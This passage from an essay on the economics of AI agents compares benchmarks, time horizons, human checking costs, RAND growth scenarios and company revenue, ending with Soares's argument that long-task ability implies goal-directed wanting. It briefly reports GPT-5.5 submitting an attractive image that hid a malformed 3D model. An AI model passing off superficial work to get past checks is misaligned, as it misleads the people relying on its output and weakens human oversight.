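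GPT-5's work beat the professional's on 39% of GDPval tasks but passed on only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects. The projects are longer, but length probably isn't the main reason for the gap, since success on them did not fall with length. The type of work differs more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or audio. Mazeika and colleagues also left most writing jobs out of the index because AI could already do many of them.

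GDPval's instructions are also unusually complete. They explain where to find the data and how to format the result, and at least three quarters of the tasks ask for no more than one file. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. A freelance project more often has several parts that must all work together. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of ten parts right, and the errors are independent, it has only a 35% chance of getting them all right. But in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the tasks in both benchmarks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions.

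Unlike on the Remote Labor Index, models did steadily worse on GDPval as tasks got longer, with their best results on tasks of under two hours. GDPval can't test the effect of price separately, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated each task's value by multiplying its length by a typical wage. The lengths are uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of five hours for the public tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses annotations from the data company Snorkel AI, gives 2.34 hours.

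### Office tasks with a measured time and a price

In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded time and price separately for 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a paper or turning an image into a spreadsheet. On average, a task took junior workers in China 2.32 hours and was priced at $6.86. About a fifth of the prices came from people who had outsourced similar work, and experts estimated the rest.

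A program scores each result from 0 to 100 for how much of the task it completes and deducts points for damage. An unusable file scores zero. The table compares the average score with averages that give more weight to longer or more expensive tasks, calculated from the totals Zhou and colleagues report. If neither length nor price affected performance, the three columns would be about the same.

| | Average score | Weighted by human time | Weighted by price |
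|---|---|---|---|
| Best human submission | 27.8 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 11.2 |

Every model did worse on longer and more expensive tasks, and so did people. Weighting by price lowers the human score by 24% and the models' scores by 11% to 24%. Weighting by time lowers the human score by 16% and the models' scores by 4% to 28%. Zhou and colleagues say the decline with length is particularly pronounced for the models, but the difference between models and people is small in these weighted scores, so much of the decline may come from the tasks or the grading.

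The grading is strict. An expert had checked the human submissions and sent inadequate ones back for revision, yet even the best submission scored zero on 29% of tasks. The scores therefore don't measure how often an employer would accept the work. Zhou and colleagues also tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Task length seems to predict difficulty fairly well within one kind of work, such as office documents or METR's software tasks, but poorly across very different kinds. Progress may also be spread across many kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI was improving gradually on a broad range of tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups. Gradual progress of this kind can increase AI's economic value without its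 task horizon first passing any particular length.

### The net value of a delegated job

Whether it pays to delegate a job also depends on costs. If *V* is the payment and *p* the chance that the agent's work is acceptable, the expected net value is

*pV* − running cost − checking cost − repair cost.

The median Remote Labor Index project is worth $200. In the 2025 tests, running an agent cost $2.34 on average and an evaluation took 11.4 minutes, which costs about $4.20 at the projects' rate of roughly $22 an hour. With Manus's 2.5% success rate, a freelancer who delegated the median project could expect a payment of $5 and would have lost about $1.50 per project before any repairs. With Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, the expected payment is $31.60. If repairs cost $5 on average, delegating is profitable as long as running the agent costs less than about $22, but Fable 5's spending limit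 was $150.

Checking the work in practice would probably take longer than it took the evaluators, who had a professional's finished version to compare it with. Superficial checks are risky. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it, but its actual 3D model was malformed. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did.

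Delegating one long job can be worth much less than delegating several short ones with the same total pay. The next table assumes that work pays $40 an hour and that an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours. With the slope used earlier for METR's curve, the agent would succeed on 86% of one-hour jobs. The table also assumes that checking takes 90 minutes for the long job and six minutes for each short one. The running and repair costs are also invented for illustration.

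| | One eight-hour job | Eight one-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if all the work succeeds | $320 | $320 |
| Expected payment | $160 | $275 |
| Running cost | $16 | $16 |
| Checking cost | $60 | $32 |
| Repair cost | $40 | $16 |
| Net value | $44 | $211 |

The short jobs are worth almost five times as much as the long job. If success did not fall with length, as on the Remote Labor Index, the agent would also complete 86% of long jobs, and the long job's net value would be $159. If 15 minutes were also enough to check it, its net value would be $209, about the same as for the short jobs. The long job is worth less to delegate only because it is more likely to fail and takes more work to check and repair.

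Running costs can also rise faster than the length of a job. Liu and Li (2026) explain in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that a coding agent reprocesses its earlier context with each new request. If every step adds the same amount of text, a job with eight times as many steps requires processing about 64 times as much text. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but without it the long job in the table could cost $128 to run, for a loss of $68.

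### Unaided agents and assisted experts

Clients pay more for a whole project than for part of one because the whole project contains more work. A freelancer would receive the same $200 for the median project whether they used Fable 5 as an assistant or delegated all the work to it. The payments in SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index therefore don't by themselves support the claim that autonomy adds value.

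Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates of time savings provide better evidence. An expert needed 404 minutes for the average GDPval task, and GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster. But a person took 109 minutes to assess the result. If the expert redoes the task whenever GPT-5's version is not better than a professional's, which happens 61% of the time, the total is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

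The expert then works only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, would have slowed the expert down.

By the same formula, a model that always succeeded would make the expert 90 times as fast without checks, but only 3.6 times as fast if each check still took 109 minutes. This fits Gwern's point about slow human overseers and supports the added-value claim for work that AI almost always gets right. GPT-5 was much less reliable than that. Experts judged about 3% of its losing deliverables catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation leaves out the harm such mistakes would do.

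The calculation also undervalues assistance, because it assumes that the expert throws away every losing deliverable and starts again. The most common verdict on these deliverables was "acceptable but subpar", so an expert could often have improved them instead. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Such work can't replace an employee's, but as a draft it could save the employee a lot of time.

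*Joules-to-GDP* describes a dataset called GDPWorks that could allow a more direct test. The dataset contains 83 professional tasks with a median length of four hours. Each task includes work by an expert alone, work by an expert using AI, and time estimates. If graders compared both kinds of work with what the same AI produces unaided, they could measure how much the expert's involvement adds and judge whether it is worth the expert's time.

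## An economic model of when to leave AI steps unchecked

In the GDPval calculation, a person needed 109 minutes to check what GPT-5 had produced in under five minutes, so the saving depended mostly on the checking. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) work out how often a firm should check. Demirer also co-wrote the study of software releases on GitHub. The paper treats a job as a fixed sequence of steps, and a person or an AI must complete every one. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it.

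A firm can handle each step in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result before going on, which is what assistance means here. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the result straight to its own next step. Automated steps occur only within a run of AI steps, which the economists call a chain, and a person checks the chain's final output. For example, if AI fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist checks only the report, the first two steps are automated and the third is augmented.

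### The cost of one check and of a run

Suppose that prompting the AI and checking its answer takes *t* minutes, and that the AI gets the step right with probability *q*. If the answer is wrong, the AI tries again. It needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so the expected human time is *t*/*q*. A run succeeds only if every step in it does, so its expected human time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ),

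where *t* is now the time needed to check the last step's output. A longer run needs fewer checks, but it is more likely to fail and need repeating.

In this example, a job has four steps that each take 30 minutes by hand, or 120 minutes in all, and a check takes 10 minutes. The table gives the expected human time in minutes.

| Success per step | Check every step | Check after every two | Check once at the end |
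|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 63% | 63 | 50 | 63 |
| 71% | 56 | 40 | 39 |
| 90% | 44 | 25 | 15 |
| 99% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

When the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking every step saves 76 minutes, about 72% of the 105 minutes saved by checking only once. Adding one check halfway through gives 91% of that 105-minute saving. Below about 63% per step, leaving the steps unchecked takes longer than checking each one, because the AI gets all four right less than one time in six.

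These shares depend heavily on how long a check takes relative to the work. If each check took 25 minutes, checking every step at 90% would take 111 minutes and save only nine, while checking once would take 38. Step-by-step help would then save about 11% as much time as an unsupervised run. The necessity claim comes closest to being true for this kind of work, because assistance saves so little time compared with an unsupervised run. But the run saves that much only if a person can check two hours of work as quickly as half an hour of it.

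### Whether long runs take longer to check

The result depends on that assumption. If checking the whole run takes 40 minutes instead of 10, the total is 61 minutes, which is longer than step-by-step checking takes, even at 90%. The two approaches take the same time when the final check takes 29 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues mention in a footnote that checking time could grow with the length of a run. They argue that extending a run would still be worthwhile if each extra step added less checking time than the step would take on its own. That is right only if the AI never fails, because each failed run means repeating the longer check. If the AI has a 90% chance of success at each step, a step takes 11 minutes on its own. If each extra step added eight minutes to the final check, a four-step run would take 52 minutes, compared with 44 if every step were checked.

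Checking time must grow at very different rates for different kinds of work. A program can check a long formal proof with hardly any human time, but a report is harder to check because it can read well and still rest on the wrong data. In the data scientist's case, the economists assume that checking the report takes the same effort whether a person or the AI did the analysis. This seems optimistic, since a data scientist who did the analysis already knows what went into it.

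Evidence from software suggests that checking AI's work is not getting easier. A study by He and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure. Using AI to review the code may not solve the problem. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% of 2,590 respondents had used AI for code review. These users found the volume of reviews slightly harder to manage than non-users did, but this may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try AI.

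*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, which depends on scarce experts and on how long errors take to show. It predicts that competition will push firms to use unverified work and that hidden risks will build up. The chaining model does not cover this case, because even its longest run ends with a person who catches every failure. It can therefore show the value of checking less often, but not the value of not checking at all.

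The model also treats repeated attempts as independent, which METR's data contradict. Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome throughout, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a step once is therefore more likely than average to fail it again, so the formula understates the cost of retrying. A sensible worker would do the step by hand after one or two failures.

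### Small improvements and sudden reorganisations

In the four-step example, AI becomes worth using once it succeeds on a third of steps, with a check after each step. At 50% it becomes faster to check after every second step, and at 71% to check only at the end. Demirer and colleagues call these points reorganisation thresholds. Between thresholds, a better model only reduces the number of retries. At each threshold, the firm changes how it works, and further improvement becomes more valuable. One more percentage point of reliability saves about 1.1 minutes just below 71% and about 2.3 minutes just above it.

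Both arrangements take 40 minutes at the 71% threshold, so the firm gains almost nothing when it first stops checking halfway. The gain grows as reliability rises further. If many firms crossed such a threshold together, usage data would show a sudden increase in unsupervised work without a matching increase in value.

A firm may even give AI a step that AI does badly. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the first of three steps 95% of the time, at the second 30% and at the third 90%. If the steps are treated separately, the first two take less time by hand, and the best arrangement takes 35.4 units of time. Giving AI all three steps and checking only the final result takes 15.6 units. AI keeps the middle step because handing it to a person would interrupt the run of AI steps. The AI needs about four attempts on average, and the model assumes that the attempts themselves take no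 time.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two do not. The firm uses no AI if the two kinds alternate, but if the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, so the firm gives them to AI.

### Tests on occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two datasets. O\*NET, the US database of occupations, lists about 18,000 tasks but not the order in which people do them, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. The other dataset contains 13,482 steps in business processes such as procurement, in an order documented by practitioners. They identified the steps AI performs from Anthropic's records of which O\*NET tasks people use Claude for. They matched each business step to the O\*NET task with the most similar description.

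AI steps did tend to occur together. Runs of consecutive AI steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupational data and 1.16 in the business processes, but they were longer than when the economists shuffled the steps at random. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to perform a task if it also performed the one just before or after, after controls for the type of occupation or activity. Whether AI performed tasks two places away made no clear difference. In the business data, AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were more scattered. The occupational data showed no clear effect of scattering, perhaps because the order of the tasks had been estimated by a language model.

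The economists describe these results as associations, not causal effects, and the results are only indirect evidence about leaving steps unchecked. Anthropic's records show that people used Claude for a task, but they don't reliably show whether people checked the result before the next one. The economists also counted augmented and automated tasks together. Neighbouring tasks may both suit AI simply because they are alike. The short average runs suggest that most AI use still covers one step at a time.

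### How reliability falls with length

If every step is equally reliable, the chaining formula makes the chance of success fall exponentially with the length of the run. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed the same pattern for METR's tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the work would take a person. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

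2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is its 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The longest task the agent completes with probability *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. For an agent with an 8-hour 50% horizon, this gives an 80% horizon of 2 hours 35 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes.

When the two models are combined, a 71% success rate on half-hour steps corresponds to a half-life of one hour, roughly what the best model had in early 2025. Under the chaining model, that is already enough to leave the whole two-hour job unchecked until the end, even though the agent would get it right only one time in four. For a long job made of many similar steps, cost is lowest when the agent works unchecked for about 1.44 times its 50% horizon, and 63% of such runs fail.

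Few employers would want to work like this. It is cheapest because a failure requires only another check and the checker catches every error. Under those conditions, the 50% horizon is a good guide to an agent's value. When undetected errors are expensive, the 99% horizon matters much more.

Ord's curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one fewer parameter. But it predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter. The curve also failed for people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The curve's constant failure rate would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

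Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), in which *s* sets the overall scale and *k* determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated a *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With a *k* of 0.6, an agent with an 8-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about 25 seconds, compared with 7 minutes under a constant rate and a little over two minutes under METR's logistic curve with the slope used earlier. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, and Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

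The failure rate may only appear to fall as a task goes on. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Average success is then 45% on 4-hour tasks and 36% on 8-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 45% on 4-hour tasks would imply only 20% on 8-hour tasks. The average falls more slowly in the mixed case because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in 2025. Zhao proved that horizon curves like METR's cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task, however precise they are. METR's repeated runs, which carry more information, gave no evidence of a fall either.

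Zhao also tested the chaining model's assumption that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and neither model was working as an agent, so the drop may be a different size in office work.

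If the direction does carry over, the chaining formula is too favourable to long runs. Zhao found that when the model started the second half of a task afresh from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Checking halfway could therefore catch errors and also make the remaining steps more reliable, but the formula leaves out the gain in reliability.

### The running cost of long tasks

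The chaining model assigns no cost to the AI's own work. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether longer horizons were coming from heavier spending. METR runs its agents until more computing stops helping, which METR (2026) describes as roughly the same as reporting the score at a high level of spending. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate comparable with a wage. At their most economical, the models on METR's chart cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, against about $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5's rate rose from about $13 an hour at a 45-minute horizon to $120 at two hours, and o3's reached $350 at an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the chart covered few models and that OpenAI's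 prices on it might be too high.

A 2026 reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, calculated the cost of individual successful runs instead. It found that models complete tasks near their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend. GPT-5's median cost for a successful run on a one-to-two-hour task was $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. Ord divided the budget by the 50% horizon alone, although the budget has to be large enough for the much longer tasks that raise that horizon. Capping spending at 1/32 of human cost barely changed how fast horizons grew. In the discussion of *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt added that METR's cost curves come from cutting agents off early, so they do not show the best performance available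 for the money.

The reply's method suits this purpose better, though counting only successes makes agents look cheaper than they are, particularly OpenAI's older reasoning models. In the four-step example, running the AI at 3% of human cost adds about four minutes' wages to step-by-step checking and about five and a half minutes' wages to the unchecked run. The unchecked run keeps its advantage until the AI costs nearly 60% as much as a person.

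Costs matter more when further progress is expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become ...* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up an already highly optimised program. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about $2,500 of human labour. Agents stopped being better value than people at spending levels ranging from $0 to $3,300.

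Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combined running costs with Ord's half-life. Human cost grows in proportion to a task's length, but an agent's cost per success grows exponentially, because longer attempts cost more and fail more often. If an agent's hourly cost is a fraction *r* of a person's wage and its half-life is *h*, it breaks even at a task length of *h* × log₂(1/*r*), excluding the cost of checking. Halving the running cost therefore adds only one half-life to the longest worthwhile task, while doubling the half-life doubles that task's length. At 3% of human cost, the limit is about five half-lives. An agent would need 33 attempts on average to succeed at a task that long, and someone would have to check and reject 32 of them, so the cost of checking would make tasks uneconomic well below that length.

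## RAND's comparison of assistive and autonomous AI, and what sales figures add

The chaining model shows when a single firm gains by leaving AI unchecked. Writing for RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimates in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* what a whole economy might gain by letting AI work on its own. The paper compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers and replicate itself. Sytsma cites Gwern's economic case for agents and tries to quantify the difference between the two futures.

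### How AI enters each economy

Both economies start from the same point in 2025 and follow a standard formula from growth economics. In Tool World, output is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *H*)^0.65,

where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology and *H* is the number of human workers. In Agent World it is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*H* + ω*N*))^0.65,

where *N* is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers each agent is worth. Sytsma tries values of ω from 1 to 10. At the upper end, an agent works around the clock at roughly twice a person's speed. If there were as many agents as workers, and each was worth one person, output would rise by 57% at once and would double after capital had grown in proportion.

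The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys. Sytsma assumes that hardware gets 15% cheaper every year and that investment in it is between 0.3% and 10% of GDP. Nobody knows how much hardware an agent will need, so the simulations cover a 1,000-fold range of values. Agents can also begin to replicate themselves in some year between 2026 and 2030. Sytsma represents this by letting each unit of hardware support more agents as prices fall.

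Research raises *A*, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. In Tool World, a human researcher with AI counts as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers. In Agent World, each AI researcher counts as 1 to 20 human researchers, and the number of AI researchers can grow with the hardware. The human workforce grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year in both worlds.

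### Twenty simulated years

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, each with a different random combination of the uncertain values.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045, its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's.

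Much of the 3.6 figure comes from a few runs with explosive growth. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65% larger than Tool World's in 2045, and at the mean rates it would be about twice as large. The 3.6 comes from averaging GDP itself across the runs, and in some of them Agent World's economy was several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with a 1,000-fold difference would add 1 to the average ratio.

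The results depended most on how many agents each unit of hardware could support, a value Sytsma classes as highly speculative. Agents' share of the research workforce also made a large difference. Growth rose only slightly where they made up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they made up over 90%, the gap between the worlds exceeded 15 points a year by 2045. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefit. However, the runs with the most AI researchers also had cheap and efficient agents, so the share itself may matter less than it appears to.

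Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, by around 0.1 points a year. In these runs, agents were inefficient and had little computing power. Another possible reason is that Tool World's formula multiplies the output of every human researcher, while Agent World's formula leaves out this help and only adds AI researchers. Agent World can therefore end up with less research when agents are scarce. A real economy that allowed agents could still use AI as an assistant, as Gwern's point about agents that decline to act implies, so these runs are weak evidence in favor of tools.

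### What the model assumes about tools

Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising", because the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth. The simulations start from the assumption that tools do little for growth, so they can't test the necessity claim.

The assumption that AI in Tool World helps only researchers, who are about 0.5% of the population, is stronger than it needs to be. It means that an accountant or programmer with an AI assistant produces no more than one without. Yet Sytsma based the boost for researchers on estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of occupations. If tools made every worker 20% more productive, the Tool World formula would give 13% more output at once and 20% more after capital had caught up, compared with the 3% that AI adds by 2045 in the simulations.

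To match Agent World's 65% advantage at the median growth rates, tools would eventually have to make everyone about 65% more productive. Merali's participants earned 71% more per minute with AI before statistical adjustment, but that was on short professional tasks, and the gain across a whole economy would probably be much smaller. So allowing for ordinary assistance would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

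Comparing the two worlds is also not a fair test of the added-value claim, because they differ in more than autonomy. Tool World has narrow, specialised systems, while Agent World has general AI that is at least as productive as the average worker. An economy could also fall between the two, with very capable agents doing the work and people approving the results. If one person could approve the work of ten agents at first and a hundred a few years later, output per person could rise quickly even though the population barely grew. How far this could go depends on how much time and effort checking takes, which the model leaves out.

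*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) comes closer to a fair test. In its model, computing power becomes AI that either works autonomously or can serve only as a co-pilot. Output is higher with autonomous AI, which mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while co-pilots mainly benefit the least knowledgeable. This supports the added-value claim in theory, but the autonomous AI can also work as a co-pilot, so it starts with more uses.

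Agent World also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so agents do what people want and never cause a disaster. Sytsma therefore measures the economic incentive to build agents if they turn out to be safe. That incentive is large. At an 8% discount rate, bringing self-replication forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's GDP at the median.

Sytsma also calculated how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth for a planner to prefer it, counting only the years to 2045. It would have to be worth 2.8 times annual GDP to a planner who hardly minds risk and 1.2 times to a very cautious one, who gives less weight to the few explosive runs. Sytsma notes that this threshold could be easy to meet if agents might cause human extinction. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

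### Revenue and the time horizon

Sales figures at least show what customers have chosen to buy. For comparison, the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured are growing about tenfold a year. An early 2026 forum post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, had reported the same rate.

OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), puts the increase at 2.6 times.

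If revenue is proportional to the horizon raised to some power, that power is the logarithm of revenue growth divided by the logarithm of horizon growth. OpenAI's revenue tripled while the horizon grew tenfold, which gives a power of ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48. This is close to 0.5, so revenue rose roughly as the square root of the horizon. The next table repeats the calculation for other periods and for Anthropic, using figures from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It assumes that horizons grew at a steady rate of tenfold a year.

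| Company and period in 2026 | Revenue multiplied by | Power of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, year to third quarter | 2.6 to 3 | 0.41 to 0.48 |
| Anthropic, year to third quarter | 12 | 1.08 |
| OpenAI, second to third quarter | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic, first to second quarter | 2.4 | 1.55 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter | 1.5 | 0.66 |

The square root fits one company over one year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the same year, slightly faster than the horizon grew, and the exponent relating its revenue to the horizon then fell by more than half from one quarter to the next. If longer horizons determined revenue in a fixed way, the exponents should be much more alike. The companies also count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes sales by its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

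Even a stable exponent would only describe two trends that rise together. For example, the balance of a savings account that pays 4% a year grows as the horizon to the power 0.017, but the AI agents METR measures don't cause that growth.

Prices and customer numbers also affect revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI cut its prices aggressively. Lower prices can leave customers better off even when they reduce revenue. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and new subscriptions raise revenue whether or not subscribers give the AI more freedom.

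### Who is paying, and for what

The figures from OpenAI's investor call divide revenue by type of customer, though a split between agents and chat would be more useful. Business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters and now makes up about half of the total, which means it rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion. That increase was about three quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth in the quarter. Consumer revenue rose by only about a fifth.

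Companies buying agents to automate work would produce this pattern, and The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to its greater focus on agents, along with new models and lower prices. But businesses also buy chat subscriptions and many other services. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that demand for image models helped raise OpenAI's API revenue. Image models need hardly any autonomy to be useful.

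Consumers still pay OpenAI about $5 billion a quarter. They probably use ChatGPT mostly for short exchanges, and if so, they are paying mainly for assistance. That is evidence against the necessity claim but not against the added-value claim, because the same customers might pay more for an agent.

High revenue does not guarantee a profit. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second. Much of the spending presumably goes toward developing future models, so OpenAI may still make money from running its current ones. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but had a 15% operating margin after excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. It attributed its loss mainly to expensive short-term computing. Neither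 company's results show whether its customers earn more from AI than they spend on it, which would be closer to a measure of usefulness.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Revenue may lag behind ability because customers take time to adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat such bottlenecks as a starting point for analysis, and ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could shorten the trials.

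Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sytsma makes the same comparison in a 2025 primer, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, and notes that those technologies took time to have their full effect. The RAND model omits this delay because it assumes a frictionless transition.

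*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes some friction in its model. As AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, the workers it displaces have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the most modest of the paper's three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

Slow organisations may be only part of the explanation, because a company that declines to delegate open-ended work may be correctly judging that agents can't do it well. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI can do on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading agents had written.

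One reply is that autonomous systems may need less organisational change than assistants. A company that adopts an assistant has to train its staff, divide each job between the person and the AI, and decide who checks what. An agent that could do a whole job might take over an existing role, using the same software and instructions as the previous employee. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. If so, agents could also do some of the reorganising.

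AI research offers some support for this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a shortage of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later. AI companies are an unusually favourable case, because their staff know the technology well and can change how they work without outside approval.

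Self-driving cars are harder to square with the reply. A passenger has almost nothing to learn, and Kapoor and colleagues describe the cars as safer than human drivers, yet the cars still meet resistance. Removing the driver makes adoption easier for the passenger, but regulators and the public then have to accept decisions that no person approved. Agents may well spread faster than assistants in internal software work, where a company can decide for itself how much freedom to give them. In medicine or transport, a system that acts alone could take longer to adopt than one that only advises.

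## Whether finishing long tasks requires wanting an outcome

RAND's Agent World assumes that agents do what people want. The danger claim is that this may be hard to arrange, because the autonomy that makes AI useful brings goals that people may not control. Soares (2023) argues briefly for this claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people had noticed that language models seemed to want very little, and asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

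### From obstacles to wants

Long tasks in the real world run into unforeseen obstacles. An agent that drifts towards a new target at each obstacle won't reliably reach its original one, so an agent that succeeds must keep returning to the original target. Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings or anything else inside the machine. So an AI that gets better at long tasks will also behave more as though it wants things.

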